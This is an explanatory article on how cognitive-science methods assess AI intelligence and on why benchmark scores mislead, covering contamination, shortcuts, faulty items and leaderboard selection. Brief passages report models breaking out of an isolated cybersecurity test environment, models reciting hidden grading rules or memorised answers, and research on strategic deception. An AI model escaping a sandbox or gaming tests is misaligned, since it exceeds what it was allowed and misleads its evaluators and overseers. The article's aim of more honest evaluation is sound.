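# Which cognitive-science tests can measure intelligence in AI systems, and where benchmark scores mislead

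## What does it mean for a test to measure intelligence?

Researchers judge the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems mainly by testing them. People then take a test score as evidence of a broader ability, such as reasoning or mathematics. Psychologists have studied how to infer a person's ability from a test score since the first intelligence tests of the early twentieth century. Researchers who study infants and animals have had to make the same kind of inference about subjects who cannot read the questions. This work produced a theory of when a test score means what its users think it means, which AI researchers have only recently begun to apply.

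Most of the AI systems being tested are large language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) defines a language model as any model that produces natural language. In practice, it is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and the largest have billions of adjustable numbers, possibly trillions. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to work through a problem at length in writing before it answers. Users usually reach a model through a harness, software that gives it inputs, memory and tools and carries out its actions. Strictly speaking, a score therefore measures the model and its harness together.

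A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats each one as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the stored answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Researchers can inspect the task and the metric but not the phenomenon itself.

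### Constructs

Analogical reasoning also can't be observed directly; a researcher sees only answers to puzzles. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's write-up of her 2025 keynote lecture, gives a typical puzzle: if abc changes to abd, how should pqrs change? The expected answer is pqrt, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. A researcher who publishes a hundred such puzzles as a test of analogical reasoning is committed to the theory that some general ability produces the answers and would also show itself in analogies between stories or legal cases.

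Psychologists call such an ability a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic treatment of the problem. Cronbach and Meehl belonged to an American Psychological Association committee that had to decide what developers should investigate before publishing a test. A developer can validate a multiple-choice spelling test by comparing its results with those from dictation. Anxiety tests are harder to validate because anxiety can't be observed directly, and every other measure of it, such as a psychiatrist's rating, is also fallible.

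They argued that a construct takes its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and, at some point, to things anyone can observe. They called this set of laws a nomological network. To validate a test, a researcher derives predictions from the network and checks whether the scores match them, rather than comparing the scores with a single standard. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct.

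Cronbach and Meehl give an imaginary example in which scores on a test X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) If X is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, another explanation is possible. X might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Cronbach and Meehl then suppose that X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Taken together, these findings fit anxiety but not ambition.

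When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the design of the experiment may be at fault, and the data alone are not enough to tell which. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark developers are only beginning to validate their benchmarks properly.

In Freiesleben's account, the psychologist Denny Borsboom objects that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size". Borsboom holds that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask a more practical question, whether the evidence warrants the conclusions that users draw. Freiesleben sides with Cronbach and Meehl for now because, he argues, work on the internals of language models has found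 mechanisms for narrow things such as addition but has not convincingly located anything as broad as reasoning. He replies to Borsboom that any real causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so a test that lacks them fails on either view. This reply supports treating correlations as necessary but not as sufficient, which matters for language models because size alone can make all of a model's scores rise together.

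### Kinds of evidence

The most basic requirement is reliability, meaning that a second measurement should give much the same score as the first. Mitchell complains that AI studies almost never check even whether a model repeats its answer when given the same prompt again. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on one scale. Both are agreement between attempts to measure the same trait, using methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. If models that do well on the odd-numbered letter-string puzzles also do well on the even-numbered ones, the test is reliable. If they also do well on analogies between stories, which share almost nothing with letter strings on the surface, that is initial evidence of a general ability. Reliability alone proves little,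 because a system that applies the same wrong rule every time will also score consistently.

To establish content validity, the tester defines the full set of relevant items and samples from it systematically. A hundred letter-string puzzles may represent that type of puzzle well but analogies in general badly. Psychologists call this failing construct underrepresentation, and Freiesleben regards it as a central threat to language-model benchmarks, whose designers often pick data because it is available.

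Convergent validity requires that scores on different tests of the same construct correlate. Discriminant validity requires that those scores correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of something else. Kearns illustrates both with mathematics. If the benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, models that score above average on one should tend to do so on the other. But if MATH scores correlate with FrontierMath scores no more strongly than with scores on geography trivia, there are no grounds for attributing them to mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

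In a well-known example from human testing, Campbell and Fiske reanalysed data that R. L. Thorndike had gathered in 1936 on a test of "social intelligence". Its section on recognising mental states correlated .31 with its section on sense of humour, and .47 with an ordinary vocabulary test. The parts of the social test correlated less with each other than with measures of general mental alertness, so the data gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability. Some AI researchers now also expect safety tests to distinguish what they are meant to measure from other things. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a rubric for judging, among other things, whether a study can distinguish strategic deception from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether it has tested explanations such as memorisation.

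Statisticians write the idea down as a latent factor model. In its simplest form, which Kearns sets out, each test-taker's results obey

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of observed test scores, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, L is a table of weights (called loadings) that fixes how much each ability contributes to each score, and e is error. Software estimates L and f from the scores of many test-takers. If analogical reasoning is a real dimension of difference between them, letter strings and story analogies should both have clearly positive loadings on the same hidden ability, and a spelling test should have a smaller one.

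Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. In Freiesleben's example for AI, a firm that picks a model to fill in tax forms based on its reasoning score should first check that reasoning scores correlate with how well models fill in the forms.

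Psychologists can come to trust a test more than the criterion first used to validate it. Alfred Binet's early intelligence scale won acceptance because children's scores agreed with their teachers' judgments. By 1955, if three teachers thought a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists trusted the score and looked for what had misled the teachers.

Mathematics shows how evidence on a criterion, the outcome a test is meant to predict, can change the case for an AI system. Mitchell quotes a group of AI scholars who warned against inferring expert-level mathematical reasoning from high scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, because such reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability. The warning was a fair objection to relying on a contest score alone. By August 2026, though, Quanta Magazine's interview with Mitchell, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*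 (2026), was covering recent AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics. People wanted the contest score to predict new mathematics, so these breakthroughs are much stronger evidence of mathematical ability than the score was, though they add little evidence of common sense.

### Valid for whom?

Cronbach and Meehl thought it naive to ask whether a test is valid. "One does not validate a test," they wrote, "but only a principle for making inferences." The same letter-string scores might support the inference that one student reasons better than another, but not that either would make a good lawyer.

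The inference also depends on who took the test. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well for people. The dog scores zero, at least partly because it cannot read, and nobody concludes that dogs have no intelligence. With language models, such a test can instead overstate ability. A person who solves pqrs has probably not seen thousands of similar puzzles with their answers, so the tester can ignore memory as an explanation. A model may have seen them all in its training data. When training data includes test items or close copies, researchers call it contamination, and it can make the same test measure recall instead of reasoning. Freiesleben concludes more generally that a test's validity depends partly on facts about the test-taker.

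Comparing people and models on a test requires what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the ability in the same way in both populations. There are reasons to doubt that it does. In people, reasoning and working memory (the capacity to hold and use information for a short time) are closely correlated, but Freiesleben cites studies from 2024 and 2025 that suggest some models combine very high reasoning scores with very low working-memory scores. Models are also an unusual population for statistics. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, that models are replaced quickly, and that they differ enormously in size, in a way that members of a human population do not.

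### Performance and competence

Performance is what a system does on a given test under given conditions, while competence is the underlying ability. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this distinction famous. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* defines competence as what one can do under favourable conditions and performance as what one does when extraneous factors intrude. For example, a person whose view of a page is blocked can't read it but still has the ability to read. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* credits the psychologist Chaz Firestone with applying the distinction to comparisons of people and machines, where differences in how researchers give the task can distort the result.

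Two hypothetical systems show why the distinction matters for a benchmark. Both score 90% on the hundred-item letter-string test. In 90 of the items, the last letter moves one place along the alphabet, and ten of those 90 use strings of more than eight letters. The remaining ten items on the test follow other rules, such as moving the first letter or reversing the string. System A works out the rule in every item but loses track of long strings, so it fails the ten items that use them. System B moves the last letter one place along whatever the example shows, so it fails the ten items that follow other rules. A researcher then gives both systems new items.

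| Items | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 90% | 90% |
| 100 new short strings, 20 of them with the common rule | 100% | 20% |
| 100 new long strings, all with the common rule | 0% | 100% |

System B relies on a shortcut, a feature that yields correct answers without the ability the test is meant to measure. System A has the ability, but an auxiliary demand, keeping track of many letters, hides it. On the original test, the shortcut raises System B's score and the auxiliary demand lowers System A's, and their scores are identical.

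In Burden's notation, ψ(π, μ) is the result that system π can be expected to achieve on item μ. A benchmark score is the average of ψ over whatever mix of items the test's author chose, so changing the mix can change the score even when the system stays the same. Burden therefore wants evaluators to report capabilities, which are properties of the system that don't depend on the mix. Here they would be "any rule, up to eight letters" for A and "one rule, any length" for B. Those descriptions predict every cell of the table, including the new ones, none of which the 90% score predicts. But to report capabilities, an evaluator must know what makes items hard, and for most abilities of interest nobody knows that very well.

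Enthusiasts can also misuse the distinction by blaming any failure on extraneous factors, and sceptics can misuse it by attributing any success to a shortcut. Either claim needs independent evidence. System A's results on short strings provide such evidence, because its errors disappear when the suspected obstacle is removed.

### Two ideas of intelligence

So far the construct has been a single ability. "Intelligence" is broader, and people who test AI systems use the word in at least two senses.

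One meaning of intelligence is doing well across many tasks. This idea comes from the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists model this correlation as a general factor, *g*. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which Freiesleben takes as the starting point for language models, puts *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with broad capabilities such as reasoning below it and narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom. Language models' test scores are also correlated. Kearns describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73 and one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores. Ilić and Gignac named this factor "Artificial General Ability". Kearns is wary of the name because a dominant factor like this can largely be a proxy for model size, which is a design choice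 that anyone can look up. Those models are now old, but the objection would also apply to newer ones that differ as much in size.

A test of this idea needs breadth and a defensible rule for choosing and weighting tasks. Breadth is hard to achieve because tasks can be combined without limit (Burden's example is solving an equation through poetry in Latin), and the number of items needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary.

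The other idea is that intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks efficiently. Its best-known advocate in AI is François Chollet, who has also defined it formally. He built a benchmark of grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to measure what he calls a human-like form of "general fluid intelligence", roughly the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems. The solver sees a few examples of a transformation and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Mitchell explains that the puzzles are meant to require only very basic concepts, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry, and that Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 private.

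A test of how fast a system learns must offer problems that are new to the test-taker, so its designers need to know something about what the training contained. It must hold prior knowledge roughly equal across the test-takers. It must also record how many examples and how much computation the learning took, since a system that needs ten thousand examples and one that needs three can end at the same score. Tests of breadth and tests of learning speed can rank the same systems differently. For example, a model trained on millions of letter-string puzzles may add to its breadth by solving them without showing how fast it learns.

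### From a score to an ability

Concluding that a model can reason by analogy because it scored 90% on the letter-string test requires several assumptions. If one of them is false, the score can overstate or understate the model's ability.

1. The score is stable. The same model in the same harness would get close to 90% again.
2. The items were new to the model, so it could not have recalled the answers.
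3. No shortcut produces the right answers. Control experiments, in which rival explanations predict different results, have ruled out the likely ones.
4. The success survives changes that should not matter to a system with the ability, such as different letters or different wording.
5. It extends to kinds of analogy that the model has not practised.
6. The correct answers come from a grasp of the relation between the strings, and would hold up if a researcher probed the same concept in several ways.
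7. The 10% of failures reflect missing ability, and no auxiliary demand or awkward answer format caused them.
8. The test relates to analogical reasoning in models as it does in people, if anyone wants to set the score beside a human baseline, the scores of a stated sample of people on the same items under comparable conditions.
9. The score predicts success with analogies outside the test, where someone has a use for them.

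## Why can a benchmark score overstate what a model can do?

### Contamination

A short formula gives the effect of contamination on a score. Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the items and always gets those right, and that its accuracy on the rest is p. Its observed score s is then

s = c + (1 − c)p

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 25% of a benchmark's questions and would answer 60% of the questions correctly without memorisation. It will score 70%, so contamination has added ten points. The inflation is c(1 − p), where c is the share of questions memorised and p is the model's accuracy without memorisation, so weaker models gain more. A model with 90% accuracy would gain only 2.5 points from the same amount of memorisation. A contaminated benchmark therefore also makes weak and strong models look closer than they are.

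Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so they have to estimate c indirectly. One way is to write an unpublished test that otherwise matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human annotators wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and the team matched them to the originals on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. The new problems were about as hard as the old ones, and no model could have memorised them, so accuracy on them estimates p. Rearranging the formula gives c = (s − p)/(1 − p). A model that scores 0.70 on the old test and 0.60 on the new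 one behaves as if it had memorised a quarter of the old one.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, but the leading models of the time lost almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest two possible explanations: strong models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them, or their developers had filtered the training data more carefully. They lean towards the first because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula also supports the first explanation, because the gap vanishes as p approaches 1, whatever c is. The lack of a gap is therefore evidence that a score is about right, but not that the training data was clean. A model with a gap can still have some ability. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6% but solved over half of the new problems.

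The method depends on how well the two tests match. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls the difference between the two scores the inflation gap. It cites a 2024 comparison of 20 models in which some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public test, even though the two sets of questions had passed four statistical checks of similarity.

Another method is to see whether a model will recite the test. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried this on four recent base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out the next questions in the test. The team counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base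 reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a misspelling in the original ("examble"), and 80.1% of GSM8K. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9.1% and 0.8%.

Qin and colleagues then rescored each model with every leaked item marked wrong. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek fell only from 77.95 to 76.48. The rescoring is deliberately harsh, since it assumes that a model could not have solved any leaked item without the leak. ERNIE's GSM8K score drops from 91.21% to 17.21%, but it could earn credit on only 19.9% of the items. These figures imply that it solved about 86% of the problems it did not recite and 92% of those it did. If the two groups were equally hard and the problems it did not recite were new to it, memorisation added about five points to its original score,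 not the 74 that rescoring removed. Memorisation could have added more if the method failed to detect some leaks.

Finished assistants show traces of the same problem. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives models tasks to do on a computer and uses hidden tests to grade the results. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, stated grading rules that were not in its instructions, according to an automatic judge that Qin and colleagues used. Its predecessor did so on one task. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have guessed some of the rules, but guessing would not easily explain the increase from one model to the next.

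Other checks on recent models have found no sign of contamination. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, released 30% of its cases in June 2026 and kept 70% private. It also tested two systems built to exploit the public cases, to learn what contamination would look like. Both were nearly perfect on those cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models evaluated showed this pattern, but many of them may have finished training before the public cases were released.

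### Similar training examples

Developers usually filter training data by removing text whose wording overlaps with a benchmark. These filters miss examples that pose the same problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call such examples semantic duplicates in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. For example, one item in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data they searched contains a different program that does the same job. A model that learned from that program can use it to construct the answer without having seen the item.

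The team could search for such cases because Olmo 3's training data is public. They searched all of the later-stage data and 1% of the initial text, and found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of the items from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

To measure how reworked test items in training data affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained three small models on 10,000 examples each, 500 of which were reworked versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. On the other half of MuSR, which had no duplicates in the training data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than copies trained on clean data. Scores on a related benchmark, TrueDetective, mostly did not rise. The researchers call this shallow generalization because the models had learned something that helped with new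 items of the same type but apparently not with reasoning in general.

The evidence for "shallow" is weaker than the evidence for the gain. Olmo 3 scored near chance on TrueDetective throughout, so that test was unlikely to detect an improvement. In another experiment, training on duplicates of MBPP items raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, which is real transfer. The team also used MBPP's duplication rate for the MuSR experiment, because Olmo 3's data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR items. The ten-point gain shows how much such training can raise a score, but it doesn't measure the inflation in any published score, and Spiesberger and colleagues describe benchmark gains as confounded rather than illusory. Still, a parallel test like GSM1k would miss this kind of inflation, because the training also raises scores on new items written to the old pattern.

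### Shortcuts

A model can use a shortcut even if no test item has leaked. Tests of image understanding measure this most clearly, because a researcher can withhold the image and see how much of the score remains. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) withheld the images in six benchmarks from four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy, and they often described in detail images they had not been given. Part of the remaining accuracy is due to chance, since one of the six benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, on which random guessing would get about half right.

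Researchers trained a text-only model on the public questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. The model had 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), which is tiny by current standards. On held-out questions, it outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Chance can't explain this result. The model could answer the questions without seeing the X-rays by using the wording of the questions and patterns in the answers.

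A model may answer questions about images without seeing them, either by learning patterns in the test's text or by using general knowledge. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes separating the two by training a "blind" model on part of a test's text and trying it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, whose questions follow templates, this training raised the blind score by 17.9 points, so the benchmark had patterns that a model could learn. On MMMU, a test of expert knowledge, the training added little, yet GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably by using general knowledge. In *MMGist* (2026), five newer, small models from different companies averaged 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams, also without images.

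Asadi and colleagues tried to repair three benchmarks by removing every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. In MicroVQA, a microscopy test, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The original score overstates GPT-5.1's ability to read microscope images, but the new score understates it. The filter also removed questions that a model had got right by luck or could have answered from the image, and it kept those whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute.

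### Faulty items

Mistakes in a test more often lower scores than raise them, because they make the grader reject good answers. They raise scores if the grader is too lenient, or if a model has memorized the answer that a faulty item requires. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on the then-standard coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified because of both faulty items and contamination. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a description of a problem in an open-source program and checks the model's fix with hidden tests.

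OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on details that a correct fix need not have. One test looked for a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description never mentions.
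- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

Even if the 362 tasks outside the audit are all sound, about 16% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. These flaws alone would make scores too low. But a model that has memorized the original fix can supply details that nobody could infer from the task description, so only a contaminated model is likely to pass a flawed task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's written reasoning mentioned roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each reproduced fixes or task descriptions from memory. This proves contamination on some tasks but gives no estimate of c, so the size of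 the inflation is unknown.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%).

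Some of these faults raise scores directly. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. About another 25% have faults that mostly make a correct answer more likely to fail. A model that failed all of those tasks could score at most about 75%, so if the engineers are right, the model that reached 80.3% passed some of them. It may have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered them, and the score does not show which.

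### Selecting the best result

A score can be too high even if every item is sound and new to the model. If a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best result, that result is probably due in part to luck. Suppose ten versions have the same true level, and each measured score is that level plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54σ above the true level. With two versions the excess is 0.56σ, and with 27 it is about 2σ. On a hundred-item test with a true accuracy of 70%, σ is about 4.6 percentage points, so the best of ten equally good versions would score around 77%.

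The best-known dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns these votes into a score for each AI model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also submits models to the leaderboard. As an experiment, they entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

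The operators, Arena, replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of ten identical copies would score about 16 points too high on average.

The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although their summary of the same simulation gives a figure of about 100 points for ten variants. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that the bias shrinks to zero as new votes come in, and that a good benchmark should help developers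 find their best model.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as inflation. Real variants differ in quality, so the top-scoring one is usually better as well as luckier, and only the luck inflates its score. Votes cast after the selection remove the luck, which supports Arena's position for any model that stays on the leaderboard long enough. Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. A fixed benchmark gets no new votes, so the bias stays in the published score unless its users retest the winner.

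Frequent testing also gives developers the questions that Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on Arena's leaderboard.

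### How common are these weaknesses?

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read those and accepted 445. Usually one expert coded each paper. A second expert independently coded 46 of the papers, and agreement averaged .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages below are approximate.

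Most papers (78.2%) defined what they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. In 12.3% of cases the developers took all their items from data that was easy to get, which statisticians call convenience sampling, and another 27.0% did so in part. This can bias a score upwards. For example, if a benchmark borrows questions from an exam that bans calculators, the numbers will suit easy arithmetic, and a model may do worse on larger ones. Reusing earlier benchmarks or human exams, as 38.2% did, makes contamination more likely. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and without these a reader can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or chance. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity.

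Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure nothing else, sample items representatively, state the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's construct validity. Their worked example, GSM8K, shows that a benchmark can fall short on several of these and still be useful. They judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, despite probable contamination and the lack of an error analysis, and object mainly when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. Their review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so its percentages may not hold for those.

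### What private and new tests can fix

Many researchers respond to these problems by keeping tests private or writing new ones. Both approaches work well against memorised items, but they are labour-intensive. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) report in *GIM* that each of their 820 original problems took about 11 hours of work, roughly 9,000 hours in all. They kept every problem private until they had tested the models, then published 615 and held back 205, so that a later gap between scores on the two sets would reveal contamination.

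Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that keeping a test secret blocks only one of five ways that answers can reach a model. A private medical test may draw on published case reports that the model has read. A question may ask the model to predict something that happened before its training ended. New items may follow a familiar template, as in the MuSR experiment. A model with tools may also find the answer during the test, such as in a program's stored version history or on the web. The main defences against this last problem are removing answers from the test environment, cutting off the network and reading the record of each run, but even these can fail. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and into outside systems, although accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key.

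Keeping test questions secret doesn't prevent shortcuts either. The text-only model in the X-ray experiment wasn't trained on the held-out questions, but they had the same patterns as the public ones. A developer has to test a model without the image or other essential information to find such patterns. Secrecy can also make faulty questions harder to find, since fewer people can inspect them. A developer who may submit many versions to a private test can still publish the luckiest score, unless the test's owner limits the number of attempts, publishes all the results or retests the winner on new questions.

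## How do control experiments rule out simpler explanations?

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed to do arithmetic, read a clock, recognise playing cards and name the composer of a piece of music. As Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, observers at first suspected that the trainer was deliberately giving Hans the answers. But Hans could still perform without the trainer there, and in 1904 an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine.

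The inquiry had ruled out signals from the trainer, but not from the questioner. Hans could still have succeeded without his trainer by watching the questioner's face and stopping his tapping when the expression changed. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans in two conditions where this explanation and the original one predict different results.

| Condition | If Hans worked out the answer | If Hans read the questioner's face | What happened |
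|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer absent | Success | Success | Success |
| Questioner doesn't know the answer | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Hans can't see the questioner's face | Success | Failure | Failure |

In 1907 Pfungst concluded that Hans could not count, calculate or read cards. Hans had learned to read tiny changes in people's faces, which the questioners didn't know they were making. Even when Pfungst tried to suppress his own, Hans still got the answers right. The control experiments in the last two rows of the table each remove something that Hans needs only if the rival explanation is true. Asadi and colleagues used the same design when they withheld the images from tests of image understanding.

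A control experiment can only rule out explanations that somebody has thought of. A draft of *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1967 experiment in which chimpanzees saw a sample, waited a moment and then had to pick the matching item from several choices. They were right more than 90% of the time, which suggested they had learned the rule "pick the same one". Further conditions showed that they had instead learned 17 separate rules about which item to choose in which situation.

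In the other example, macaques had to tell apart different numbers of shapes. More shapes usually cover more of the picture, so a monkey could succeed by comparing areas. When the researchers held the total area constant, the shapes had to shrink as their number grew, so a monkey could go by the size of a single shape instead. The researchers ended up with seven sets of pictures, each blocking a different way to succeed without any sense of number.

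### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. This rule became known as Morgan's canon.

In a blog post for the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Voudouris discusses a cat described by the nineteenth-century naturalist George Romanes. The cat used to open a door by jumping up to the handle, pressing the latch with one paw and pushing against the doorpost with her hind legs. If she understood the latch, she could probably open slightly different doors. If she was imitating people, she would need to have seen someone open the door. If she had learned by trial and error, a new design of door would probably defeat her, and if she had learned to associate the action with the door's colour, repainting it might stop her. Without tests on other doors, Morgan's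 canon favours the last two explanations.

The objection to the canon is that rejecting an ability needs evidence too. "She learned it by trial and error" is as much a claim about the cat as "she understood the latch", and a researcher who points out that the lower explanation is possible has not shown that it is true. The lower explanation is also not always the simpler one. The chimpanzees' 17 rules were a lower explanation than a general idea of sameness, but a single rule would have been simpler. Researchers established the 17 rules by experiment and could not have inferred them from the canon, which is most useful as advice about what to test next.

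Animal researchers also use the word "functionally" to describe a behaviour without deciding what produces it. Adult meerkats give injured prey to pups that are too young to hunt, and do so less as the pups grow. Most definitions of teaching require the teacher to have some idea of what the pupil knows, and nobody has shown that meerkats do, so researchers say that meerkats "functionally" teach. In a draft paper, Rane and colleagues suggest a similar label for language models that pass tests of reasoning about other minds.

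### Do infants prefer helpers?

Psychologists often test rival explanations over many years and in several laboratories. One of Mitchell's examples began in 2007, when J. K. Hamlin and colleagues showed infants as young as six months a puppet show with wooden shapes. A circle tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one scene a triangle pushed it to the top, and in another a square pushed it down. The infants could then reach for either shape, and nearly all reached for the triangle. Control conditions suggested that they were not simply choosing upward over downward motion. The researchers concluded that infants who can't yet speak prefer individuals who help others.

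In 2012 a group led by D. Scarf noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top of the hill in the helping scene, but never bounced in the hindering scene. The infants may have just liked the bouncing. The group repeated the show with the bounce in the helping scene, the hindering scene, or both. If infants prefer helpers, the position of the bounce should make no difference. But the infants tended to choose the character from the scene with the bounce, and when both scenes had one, their choices split evenly.

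Hamlin replied in 2015 with new experiments, which indicated that small differences in Scarf's version might have kept infants from seeing that the circle was trying to get up the hill. In 2024 a third group repeated the original study with many more infants in 37 laboratories and found no significant preference for the helper.

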